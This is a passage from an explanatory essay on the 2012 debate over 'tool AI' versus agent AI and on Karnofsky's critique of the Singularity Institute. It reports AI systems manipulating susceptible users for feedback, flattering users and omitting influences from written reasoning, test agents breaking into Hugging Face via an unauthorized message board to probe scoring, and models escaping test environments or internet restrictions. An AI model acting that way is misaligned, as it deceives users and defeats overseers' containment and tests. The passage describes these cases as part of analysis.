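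*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, is closer to the case of the patient. The researchers trained language models to get good feedback from simulated users, and some models learned to manipulate users to get it. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, a model could learn to identify them and treat everyone else normally. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce this behavior in a system that only writes text, without anyone intending it. Because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often this happens in real products.

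These results support Yudkowsky's point that explaining means choosing among messages. They don't refute Karnofsky's definition, because today's assistants lack the fixed display procedure it requires. But roughly as Yudkowsky expected, those assistants learned to explain things well largely through training on human text and human approval, and nobody has produced a fixed display procedure that can do the same job.

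Yudkowsky was also right that people would struggle to read the internal models of powerful systems. An AI assistant can write out its reasoning in plain English, which is useful evidence, but researchers have repeatedly found that this text can leave out things that influenced the answer, so it isn't a dependable record.

Karnofsky did better than Yudkowsky on the first of the four unexplained parts, understanding what a user wants. Yudkowsky treated this as a deep problem that stood in the way of any useful tool. Developers have since made great progress on it by building systems, testing them and correcting them, much as Karnofsky said they would. If someone asks a current assistant to free up storage space, it will usually warn that deleting a music collection means losing the music. A system can know what people value and still flatter them instead of giving good advice, but that knowledge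 removes one of the obstacles that had made a printed plan seem hopeless. Researchers also discovered the flattery by using the systems and measuring their answers, while developers could still correct the systems.

### "Scientist AI" as a formal specification

Yudkowsky had asked for a design in mathematics instead of English. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it, without goals or actions of its own. One part, a world model, produces theories to account for the data, and a second part uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

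In outline, the system gives each theory *T* a probability that depends on how plausible the theory was beforehand and how well it predicts the data D:

P(*T* | D) ∝ P(*T*) × P(D | *T*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To answer a question, the system averages the theories' answers, weighting each by that theory's probability. If a theory with a probability of 0.8 gives a drug a 90% chance of being safe, and one with a probability of 0.2 gives it a 10% chance, the answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

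Like the Scientist AI, AIXI averages over many possible explanations of the world and favors simple ones. But AIXI then searches for the policy that will bring the most reward, a step the Scientist AI doesn't have. Averaging over explanations improves on Karnofsky's first sketch, which predicted a single outcome for each action. With averaging, the user would learn that the drug had a 26% chance of being unsafe.

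The design also addresses self-fulfilling predictions like the one that killed the patient. A system that is rewarded when its forecasts come true can gain by making forecasts that make themselves come true. Bengio and colleagues want to train the system towards the probabilities that follow from its prior assumptions and data. Those probabilities are fixed before anyone reads the answer, so the system gains nothing by choosing an answer for its effect on the reader.

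That reasoning applies to a system that calculates the probabilities exactly, which no computer can do for theories of the whole world. A neural network would have to approximate them, and its errors might not be random or harmless. Yudkowsky's question about gliders also remains. The network's theories must contain something that corresponds to "the patient is harmed", and the designers must be able to find it and confirm that it means what they think it means. Bengio and colleagues want the system to state its theories in a form that people can interpret, but this is one of the goals their research has yet to achieve.

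A critic can also object that a careless user could turn the tool into an agent by asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer automatically, and repeating the process. Bengio and colleagues recognize this possibility. They also propose using the Scientist AI to check agents. It would estimate the probability that another system's intended action will cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high. It would do this faster than any human reviewer could, and the safety of this arrangement would depend on the accuracy of the estimate.

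## Whether developers would stop at tools

Even if Karnofsky was right that a tool would be safe, it would not protect its users from an agent that somebody else built. Both sides of the 2012 exchange thought that a single unsafe AGI could cause a disaster, so the value of tool AI also depends on whether everyone able to build an agent would choose not to.

### A loop around a predictor

Tallinn thought that the step from a tool to an agent was very short. In May 2011 Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed what would happen if someone connected a trivial "master" program, as Tallinn called it, to Karnofsky's advice-giving machine. The master program needs a measurable goal and a few instructions, roughly these:

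1. Ask the predictor which action would do most for the goal.
2. Carry out that action.
3. Add the result to the data and go back to the first instruction.

Tallinn imagined a master program that repeatedly queried the predictor for data packets to send over the internet to reduce atmospheric oxygen. The predictor would still only answer questions and have no goal of its own, but the two programs together would be an agent. The master program could also query for improvements to the predictor's code and install them, creating the self-improving machine that Karnofsky considered unlikely. Tallinn added that a user who wanted to take over the world might destroy it by accident, through a bug in the master program or an ambiguous question.

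Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, and he called doing that "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". When Tallinn asked whether the extension was rather trivial, he answered, "Probably though not definitely." He suspected that a program that could only send packets of data might achieve less than a well-funded, able-bodied human. He knew the argument that a smarter machine would work out how to overpower people, as people had worked out how to kill elephants, and he thought it was probably correct.

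That concedes most of the engineering point. The remaining disagreement was about what developers would do. In June Karnofsky wrote that software only gives advice until humans decide to connect it to something that acts, and that they don't do so until they are very confident it is safe. He was willing to bet that developers would use an early AGI in clearly safe ways, such as asking it for improvements and considering them, and would not give it open-ended authority to intervene in the world. His car example was already doubtful, because Google had announced a project to build self-driving cars seven months before he wrote.

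*Tools want to become agents* (2014) suggests that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan for reaching a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the tool, which is smart and may be able to improve itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The post calls this argument fairly weak. A user could tell the tool to exclude such plans, but a user who is losing to a competitor may welcome the advice.

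### The seventh team

In his July 2012 reply, Muehlhauser argued that people have a reason to build agents because agents are powerful. Even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, he argued, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. He therefore considered it a common mistake to say that everyone would be fine if people just built tools, but noted that Karnofsky had not made it.

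The more teams there are, the more likely it is that at least one will build an agent. If each of seven teams has a 90% chance of refraining and decides independently, the chance that all of them refrain is 0.9^7, or about 48%. With 20 teams it is about 12%. Real teams do not decide independently, however. A law or an alarming accident could make them all refrain, and one team's success with an agent could lead the rest to build their own.

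Yudkowsky argued that most existing software already acts without asking. Besides computer memory and car engines, his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* mentions factory robots, which do the work themselves instead of telling a worker how to move through a bracelet with blinking lights, and high-frequency trading programs, which place orders within microseconds. He thought designers were simply weighing the benefits of human advice against the drawbacks, and usually left it out because it was too slow or added too little. He thought it survived mainly where people could still do something that machines could not, as when a mathematician suggests a route to a proof and a program follows it.

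Readers added their own examples in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 discussion. One listed autopilots, guided missiles and pacemakers. Another already owned a robot that cleaned the living room. This reader expected that the technology for a tool AGI would also provide the technology for an agent AGI, and that demand for agents would not fall.

None of these machines is general. A pacemaker's designers can list nearly everything it might do, which is largely why people let it work unsupervised. Still, the examples show that people don't insist on approving every action when doing so is burdensome, which is a reason to doubt they would insist on it with an AGI.

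### Karnofsky's answer to the race

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* addresses a version of the race argument that Karnofsky had heard before he wrote the essay. He did not deny that people might build agents to gain power quickly, but he replied that this did not support the institute's conclusion. It was already conventional wisdom, he argued, that letting a computer act in the world is extremely dangerous until one is very sure that it will help. A programmer who launched an agent anyway would be ignoring that advice out of shortsighted greed, and would presumably ignore Friendliness theory too, since using it would slow the project down just as testing would. Karnofsky concluded that the right remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

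This is a good reply to the institute, but it applies equally to Karnofsky's own proposal. A programmer who won't use Friendliness theory won't take advice to build a tool either. So Karnofsky in effect conceded that tool AI offers no protection against a reckless builder, and that someone else has to stop the builder. He did not say who that would be, or how they would learn of the project in time.

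Karnofsky also considered only two sorts of developer, the careful and the reckless. A company may want to be careful and still lose customers if its product waits for approval at every step while a rival's does not. Such a company would probably adopt a safety method that did little harm to its business, so research on making agents safe could be useful to it. Tallinn had raised this kind of pressure in 2011, when he said he expected groups with competing systems to cut the time their machines spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure existed but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner would win within days. So far no AI system has given its owner a lead like that. Several companies have competed for years with systems of similar ability, which gives the pressure Tallinn described a long time to affect what they build.

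### Gwern on why agents would win

Gwern, a writer on statistics and AI, developed the argument about competition and added one about learning in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016. Gwern argued that agents would earn more money than tools and would also be more intelligent.

The economic part relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a process spends a fraction *p* of its time on one step, and someone makes that step *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

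1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a program takes an hour to draft a plan and a person takes an hour to review it. Making the program ten times faster cuts the total from 120 minutes to 66. No further speedup could bring it below 60, because the review still takes an hour. Removing the reviewer would cut the total from 66 minutes to six. As the program gets faster, the review takes up a larger share of the total time, and the program's owner gains more by skipping it.

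Gwern's example was high-frequency trading, where a firm that waited for human approval would lose to firms that did not. Trading without approval is risky. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders that lost the firm more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern thought this unsurprising, since no firm in that business could have many people checking its programs and stay profitable.

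People may also stop being useful as reviewers. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Having a human on the team could then make it weaker. This undermines the assumption that human approval always makes a system safer, though chess has clear rules and computers are far better at it than people.

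Gwern observed that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose, for example, that a drug works only above some dose, and that the threshold is one of 1,000 possible doses. A system that chooses its tests can find the threshold in about ten by halving the range each time, while one that receives results for random doses will usually need hundreds to locate it exactly. Gwern found similar choices at every level of machine learning: which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to train on, how to design the next network and which experiments to run. In what he called a trivial proof, he also argued that because an agent can always choose only to report, the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

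The proof covers only performance, so a buyer who also cares about safety can still choose the weaker system. The argument about learning also uses the word "action" very broadly. A network that focuses on part of an image is making a choice in Gwern's sense, but it has done nothing outside the computer, and Karnofsky would have had no objection to it. Only the last kind of choice, running experiments in the world, clearly requires what Karnofsky meant by an agent. Even then, a tool can recommend the next test for a person to carry out, though this adds the delay that Amdahl's law describes.

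Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. His prediction about learning had a mixed record at first, because the systems behind the major advances of 2018 to 2023 learned mainly by predicting text that people had collected for them. Gwern later added that he had thought the idea that a tool might contain agent-like planning processes was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could imitate agents after training only to predict text. The text came from people pursuing goals, so a good predictor had to be able to continue a description of someone pursuing a goal.

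### Drexler on services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, offered a different picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each of which would do a limited task with limited resources and then stop. One service might translate a document, another design a part for an engine, and a third test the design. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection as a whole could come to do everything an AGI could do. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services", and he thought people worried too much about a single machine with general abilities and goals of its own.

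Drexler answered the race argument by saying that nobody would need a unified agent to compete. If a company could buy superhuman engineering and superhuman planning as separate services, he argued, a machine that combined them to pursue its own long-term goals would add danger and little value. He also argued that automated AI research could still be fast under human oversight, because people could oversee its aims and resources without approving each step. Some of the services he described would act in the world, which makes them agents by Karnofsky's definition. Drexler relied on limits to each task to keep them safe, whereas Karnofsky relied on a person to carry out the tool's plan.

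Part of this resembles what companies now sell. A customer typically gives a system a job, such as fixing a bug, and the job ends when the bug is fixed. Large jobs are often divided among several copies of a model. But Drexler expected competence to be spread over many specialized systems, whereas developers found that one large model trained on a wide range of data could write software, translate and plan. Instructions and permissions limit what such a model does in a given service, but its abilities remain general, so the service's safety depends on whether those limits hold.

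### From answering questions to taking actions

The first widely used general systems were much like Karnofsky's tools. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could do little except write replies. Its model had been trained to predict text and then to answer questions. If someone asked it to plan a trip, it wrote a plan, and the user decided whether to book anything.

In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (April 2023), West asked whether people could now judge the 2012 dispute. One respondent on LessWrong credited Karnofsky for making a prediction at all. Another thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because the new systems were far more general than supporters of tool AI had expected but extremely unlike agents. He had assumed that such generality would require agency. A third thought developers were already moving towards agents by default. He said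 he would count himself very wrong if the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete five years later and people had not deliberately held them back.

By the time West asked, the programmer Toran Bruce Richards had already built the master program Tallinn described. He released it as Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, 16 days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Given a goal by a user, the program prompted GPT-4 for the next step, carried it out, such as by searching the web, added the result to the prompt and repeated the process. Tallinn was right that the loop was trivial to write, but Auto-GPT often repeated itself or strayed from its task, so Karnofsky was also right to doubt that a loop would be enough to make a system powerful.

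An improvement in accuracy that a user would hardly notice in a single answer can make an agent reliable enough to be useful, because errors compound over many steps. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99.5% per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time.

Developers got this improvement partly from better predictors and partly from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program gives the model a task, lets it try a series of actions and scores the result. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring series more likely. In *Introducing deep research*, OpenAI (2025) described a system trained this way on real tasks that required a web browser and a programming language. *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, published in July 2025, announced a version of ChatGPT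 that could operate its own virtual computer, fill in forms and make purchases. This product abandoned most of Karnofsky's design but kept one part of it, since it asked the user's permission before taking consequential actions.

The research organization METR estimates how long a task such systems can complete half the time, measuring length by the time skilled people need for the task. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4. By May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, which is about the longest its current tasks can measure reliably. These figures come from tests and don't measure how long people let a model work unsupervised in practice.

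The companies' reports on their own research come closer to that. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise the work and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Both companies have an interest in impressive figures. Even so, the figures describe systems that act for hours with occasional human help, which is very different from a tool that displays a map.

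### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some agents have gone well beyond what their makers asked of them. The clearest case so far began on 11 July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for computer security skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

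METR investigated and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

The agents used intruders' methods while working on security problems, so the incident is not evidence that an agent doing someone's accounts would do the same. But it does bear on the 2012 dispute. Karnofsky had expected that only a greedy programmer who ignored conventional wisdom would let a dangerous agent loose, but OpenAI had a safety policy and believed it had contained the test. The incident also differs from Muehlhauser's example, in which six teams were careful and a seventh was careless, because OpenAI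 was one of the leading developers. The measures that failed were security measures, the remedy Karnofsky had recommended, although he had meant them to restrain people.

### How each side's prediction looks now

Karnofsky arguably described the first general systems better than his critics did. He said that the default picture of AGI should be a tool, while the institute's writers had mostly discussed a machine that pursued a goal from the start. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 gave advice to people who decided what to do with it. They were useful without having rewritten their own code or been given a utility function covering everything people value.

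The critics better predicted what came next. Within three years of ChatGPT's release, the leading developers were all selling systems that took actions, for much the same reasons that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had given. In 2025, Yudkowsky and the researcher Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On its companion website, *Aren't AIs just tools?* notes that companies are trying to make their systems agents because this makes business sense and users want it. It also mentions that OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

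Karnofsky can reply that he never expected people to stop at tools. He had allowed for a tool collecting more data on its own as people came to trust it, and at the end of the plan he put to Yudkowsky in 2012, he wrote that "more automation may be called for" once the system had reliably produced safe policies. Software companies have followed a similar sequence, first selling programs that suggested a line of code, then programs that wrote whole files for approval, and later programs that ran the code themselves.

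Karnofsky wrongly expected people to wait until they were very sure each step was safe before taking it. Developers have instead released agents while saying publicly that they don't fully understand them, and have corrected faults as they appeared. Karnofsky favored this kind of development by experiment, but he assumed it would be done with more caution. Tallinn's forecast was probably the most accurate, since today's agents are predictors run in a loop, although training has also changed the predictor to suit the loop. All of these systems fall short of the AGI discussed in the 2012 exchange, and people might become more careful if a machine could plainly overpower them.

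### Proposals to build only tools

Some people now want the law to require developers to stop at tools. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments prevent anyone from building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Developers could still build powerful tools that lacked at least one of the three. Bengio's "Scientist AI" would be one such tool. Aguirre also wanted legal limits on the computing power used to train and run a model, and strict liability for makers of the most dangerous combination, who would have to pay for any harm even if nobody could prove negligence. His plan comes close to what Karnofsky recommended against reckless builders, because it relies on stopping them rather than persuading them.

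One reply is that developers can't reliably make a tool even when they want one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their book's website that AI systems tend to become more driven and behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. This is plausible for systems that learn by completing long tasks, since that training rewards persistence. It is less convincing for a model trained only to predict text or estimate probabilities, and a ban could treat the two kinds of training differently.

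The more common reply is that somebody will build agents whatever the rules are. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a 2024 post, considers restricting agents while promoting language models as tools, but argues that this probably wouldn't work because researchers love making things. It warns that good planning tools could then accumulate until someone built an agent, which could use them all at once. It therefore proposes speeding up research on agents and slowing down the tools, so that the first influential agents have less to exploit. This makes sense only if a ban is sure to fail and people can learn from the early agents without too much harm. The second condition is a large gamble. Companies have also developed the models and the agents together, so there has been no long period in which only the tools advanced.

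In the 2012 discussion of objection 2, a reader compared a tools-only policy to asking the world's scientists not to build an atomic bomb. The reader argued that once people know something is possible, they don't rest until they have done it. Another reader pointed out that, as far as anyone could tell, nobody had built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting fallout. But this reader also thought that such bombs require huge facilities and political will, whereas an agent might require only the knowledge of how to write one.

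Training the most capable models now also requires huge facilities, which governments can inspect, but turning a finished model into an agent by running it in a loop does not. A limit on computing power could therefore restrict how capable the underlying predictor becomes. It would do little, though, to stop someone from turning a model into an agent once a developer has published it for anyone to download. An effective rule would probably have to cover who may run the most capable models and what those models may connect to.

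In September 2026 OpenAI gave a small demonstration that a developer can disconnect its models from tools after connecting them. During a training run, an agent had got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. "Tools" here means the browsers and other programs that a model operates, so a model without them is much closer to a tool in Karnofsky's sense. OpenAI meant the pause to be temporary and said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

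## The institute's track record and competence

The institute's leaders answered much of Karnofsky's criticism by saying that the world needed experts on the whole problem of AI risk and that the institute existed to gather them. The strength of that answer depends on the institute's ability to find such people and direct their work, which Karnofsky doubted.

The institute was not repeating work already known to succeed, so Karnofsky gave heavy weight to the general competence of its people. He also warned of survivorship bias, which arises when people judge a new organization's chances by the organizations they have heard of, most of which did well. If 5 of every 100 ambitious new charities achieve something important, and a donor has heard of those 5 and only 5 of the others, he may give a newcomer a 50% chance when the true figure is 5%. For this reason Karnofsky would have been extremely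 wary of an organization that seemed incompetent, even if he had fully accepted its mission and seen nobody else pursuing it.

He made six complaints. He had raised two of them, about endorsements and feedback, with the staff in February 2011, so readers can compare the staff's answers at the time with the official reply of July 2012.

### Unclear arguments

Karnofsky had read a very large share of the institute's public writing and found no clear response to any of his three main objections. Since the institute wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI, he took this as a sign that it was not doing its job well.

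Muehlhauser agreed in part in his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He quoted the blogger Chris Hallquist, who had tried to write about Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson. Hallquist had filled the gaps in Yudkowsky's arguments with his best guesses and "still ended up with very little". Muehlhauser wrote that he knew the feeling. He blamed a shortage of people who were clever enough to do the research and would also accept a charity's salary and give up a university career. He added that Bostrom would probably need more than two years to write a book covering only a small part of what researchers had worked out in conversation.

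That last excuse is also a problem, because if most of the reasoning existed only in conversation, outsiders could not check it and the staff could not learn from outside criticism.

Muehlhauser thought the institute had raised awareness of AI risk well through work such as the Sequences and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction. He believed these had drawn more attention than a set of precise academic papers normally would. He may have been right, but a reader who became interested through the fiction would still have had trouble finding a clear argument.

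### Few impressive endorsements

In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky observed that many impressive people spoke at the Singularity Summit but few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. Besides Thiel and Tallinn, the staff offered only what they called smaller signs, such as Google hiring a friend of the community for its AGI team.

By 2012 people had also pointed Karnofsky to Ray Kurzweil. He had watched Thiel and Kurzweil speak at Summits and thought both disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which fits badly with the belief that AGI will be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky suspected they valued the conference, or ambitious technology in general, more than Friendliness theory. Clear public statements from them in favor of the theory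 would have shifted his view somewhat.

Muehlhauser conceded that this complaint was generally true. He was proudest that the leading AI textbook discussed work by Yudkowsky and by Steve Omohundro, a researcher associated with the institute, while ignoring the older and much larger academic field of machine ethics. That discussion was not necessarily an endorsement. He also said that, to his knowledge, the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. In February 2011 the staff had told Karnofsky they were seeking more prestigious affiliations, so either little had come of that work or Muehlhauser, the new director, did not know about it.

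Karnofsky's passage on endorsements omits Tallinn. Karnofsky had told the staff that a conversation with Tallinn might push him toward changing his mind, and Tallinn then defended the institute's reasoning to him for weeks. Tallinn was a successful programmer who had looked for a rebuttal, but his support was weaker evidence than support from several AI researchers would have been, because they would have been more likely to notice a mistake.

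### Avoiding tests

Karnofsky thought the institute had passed up the chances it had to learn whether its work was any good. A company can learn from its sales whether people want its product, but the institute's theory would face its real test only when somebody built an AGI, so it had to find other ways to check its work.

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky told the institute's staff that he saw few achievements of theirs that many people had attempted and few had managed, such as patents, commercially viable inventions or publications outside philosophy. He did not think the mission required any of these. But he said that people with rare insight should be able to turn it into something outsiders would recognize, and that trying would hold them accountable to something other than their own intuitions.

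The staff agreed that they needed to prove themselves, and said they were trying to do so partly by publishing in academic journals. Vassar's proposed "Persistent Problems Group" was another way. This panel of well-known experts would sort out the scientific literature on popular but poorly understood subjects such as nutrition, to show that skill at making sense of the world exists. The staff attributed their lack of results so far to frequent changes of course. Yudkowsky, for example, had been creating a programming language called Flare, but dropped it when he decided it solved the wrong problem. Karnofsky thought this reasonable, but as an outsider he would wait for achievements.

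Karnofsky and the institute's staff disagreed about commercial products. The staff feared that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI could help someone build an Unfriendly one. Karnofsky replied that they could work in harmless areas, such as speech recognition and translation. The staff's worry looks better founded now than it did then, because a breakthrough in translation led to powerful general systems. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network design they tested mainly on translation, and nearly all of today's large language models are based on it. But only inventions that advance AI pose this danger, and Karnofsky would have accepted impressive work of other kinds.

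Muehlhauser's reply gave a different reason for avoiding products: they would distract the staff from their main work. He wanted quick tests wherever feasible, but pointed out that a forecast about the next 30 years can't be tested quickly. He then weakened this defense by mentioning the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, which studied equally distant questions and had many peer-reviewed publications. Bostrom had also won major awards. Oxford's name no doubt helped, but the comparison shows that a group can work on a distant problem and still have outsiders judge its work.

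Karnofsky welcomed the strategic plan and monthly updates that the institute had begun to publish, but he found no clear goals in them that anyone could use to measure its performance. Some of the listed goals were very basic, such as designing a new website. Others were vague, such as "publish more papers", which didn't specify how many.

### Rationality and success

The institute's people wrote a great deal about how to think well, and Karnofsky thought much of this writing implied that they did so better than other people. The institute was also spinning off the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) to teach the subject. Karnofsky had enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with very little in them, but he compared them to an enjoyable series of essays about what makes a good basketball player, which would not show that its author could play.

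Holden Karnofsky looked for successful companies, prestigious awards, clear innovations, wealth or power, and found less than he would expect from people who proposed to train others in rationality. He cited Yudkowsky's warning not to define the rationalist as anyone other than the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility".

Karnofsky thought this unsupported confidence was already doing harm. When outsiders rejected the institute's arguments, its people often seemed to blame the outsiders' reasoning, which gave them little reason to improve the arguments. He also thought they were too inclined to hire and listen to people who shared their assumptions, and that they trusted untested theories too much, as he had argued in objection 1.

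Muehlhauser replied that rationality, as cognitive scientists use the word, predicts success only weakly, even when other things are equal. He said that inheriting a billion dollars is a more reliable route to success, and that the next best is being born and raised to have an excellent work ethic. He read Yudkowsky's warning as advice never to envy another person's mere choices, which still allows envy of their money or talent.

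In the comments, Karnofsky maintained that rationality strongly predicts success among people as privileged as the institute's staff. Muehlhauser replied that the studies showing a weak link had examined privileged Westerners, and asked whether Karnofsky had a different measure in mind.

Muehlhauser reported that LessWrong readers had done better on tests for reasoning errors than any other group he knew of. For example, psychologists test whether the number on a spinning wheel affects people's estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. One commenter observed that these errors are the most obviously irrational ones but not the most important. A person might avoid all of them and still never ask an experienced manager for advice. The results are some evidence for Muehlhauser's claim that LessWrong readers reasoned unusually well, but little evidence about whether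 they could run an organization.

Even a weak link between rationality and success can matter when judging a whole group. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of ordinary educated people achieve something outstanding, compared with 20% of unusually rational people. If one person has achieved nothing outstanding, the odds that he is unusually rational are multiplied by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so a probability of 50% falls only to 47%. If none of the ten members of a group has achieved anything outstanding, and their cases are independent, the factor is 0.89^10, or about 0.31, so the probability that they are an unusually rational group falls from 50% to about 24%.

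The real cases were not independent, because the staff had all chosen modestly paid work on an unpopular cause, which made each of them less likely to gain wealth or prizes. Karnofsky's complaint also covered the institute's supporters, who included the very successful entrepreneurs Thiel and Tallinn. Karnofsky's evidence is therefore weaker than the calculation suggests, but Muehlhauser's point about individuals does not eliminate it.

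Muehlhauser thought the institute's people were generally more rational than most, but admitted that they, including him, had often overestimated themselves. He called its leaders "pretty irrational about organizational development at many times". He had argued internally for helping to launch CFAR partly because the staff needed to improve their rationality.

### How the staff spent their time

Karnofsky's fifth complaint was that the institute spent most of its time on things other than AI or Friendliness theory. The staff's account of their work in February 2011 supports him. Yudkowsky was writing his books on rationality and planned to attend an AGI conference at Google to make contacts for a future team. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications. Two other researchers were preparing material for the Google conference, and Vassar was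 planning his panel of experts. The visiting fellows' work was the closest on this list to Friendliness theory. They were trying to model Friendliness and refine a theory of how an ideal agent should make decisions. They were also thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of other civilizations.

Karnofsky could see one justification for teaching people to think rationally, which was that more of them might then come to support the institute's mission. But this assumes that rational people tend to reach the institute's conclusions, so the institute would have even more reason to test whether its own views came from superior rationality.

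Muehlhauser thought this complaint was easy to answer. He said a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. The institute had had neither until very recently, so it had concentrated on building a movement that could supply them. He credited the Summit with bringing in Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who later wrote academic papers about the singularity.

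One reader of *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* asked how he could know that donations would not fund movement-building that never led to real progress. He thought it natural for people to settle for support work when they got stuck on a hard problem. Another replied that persuading people not to build something dangerous was part of the mission. The first reader saw no evidence that anyone likely to create an AI soon had been dissuaded. A third suggested looking for young people who had planned careers in AI research but chose safety work instead, though he could not name any.

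The institute had little theory to show potential donors and recruits. Finding money and recruits before hiring a team made sense, but it does not explain this lack, because a document on the open problems in Friendly AI would mainly have taken Yudkowsky's time. It would also have helped to attract the mathematicians the institute wanted. Muehlhauser had been urging the institute to produce one since he joined in September 2011, and Yudkowsky now planned to start writing it in mid-August 2012.

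### The theft

Karnofsky's last complaint was that someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute in 2009. This sum was about 22% of the institute's $541,080 budget for that year, and slightly more than it was paying Yudkowsky and Salamon together in early 2011. Karnofsky thought that a theft this large at such a small organization showed a major failure in hiring, financial controls or both. He had also seen no satisfactory public statement from the institute about what had happened or where the case stood.

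In July 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that two former employees had stolen the money. Earlier that year the institute had won stipulated judgments (court judgments on terms both sides have agreed to) that required both of them to repay everything, and it had so far recovered several thousand dollars. It had also merged its bank accounts so that there were fewer to watch. At least three staff members now checked them regularly, as did a treasurer who was neither an employee nor a board member.

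Muehlhauser's reply answered only part of Karnofsky's request. It did not explain how the two employees had taken the money or why nobody had stopped them sooner. In a comment in May, he had also dated the theft to 2010 instead of 2009. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a 2012 discussion of this part of the essay, one reader guessed from the civil judgments that the criminal case had failed, but a civil judgment doesn't show what prosecutors did.

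To its credit, the institute disclosed the theft even though its directors expected donors to punish it for doing so, according to someone who had attended the board meeting. This person said the directors did not want a secret that others could expose and thought they owed donors honesty. The same person had also read that people who embezzle from charities typically move through several before one reports the crime. Muehlhauser knew of another charity that had lost more and told nobody. Comparing the institute with charities that have reported no theft may therefore make it look worse than it was.

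Another reader said that a friend studying accounting would never donate to an organization without an independent audit. Muehlhauser said that California required audits only of charities that received at least $2 million a year in donations, far more than the institute did. He was hiring a bookkeeper to get the accounts ready for an audit. The institute's books were thus still not ready for one at least two years after a large theft.

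### An argument over a beginners' handbook

Some of the harshest criticism came from Muehlhauser himself. On the day of publication he listed the changes the institute had made since September 2011. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that these changes "would not and could not have happened" without more funding than in earlier years.

Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He wrote that many of the changes had cost almost nothing, and that others had cost less than things the institute had already paid for, such as apartments in Berkeley for visiting fellows. In the comments below Karnofsky's essay, he listed what had been missing, including a strategic plan, a donor database, basic management and proper accounting. He said all of it came "literally from the *Nonprofits for Dummies* book", and he blamed "a gap in general rationality" rather than a lack of money. When he became Executive Director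 and called the institute's advisors, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

Yudkowsky then explained that he had not meant to blame everything on a lack of money. He had known he could not run the organization and had hoped others would run it while he did research and wrote the Sequences, but they had not managed it either. He said funding had mattered because it kept the institute going until it could take a chance on hiring Muehlhauser. After they talked, Muehlhauser reported that some of what he had considered foreseeable mistakes by Yudkowsky no longer looked like mistakes, or looked less foreseeable.

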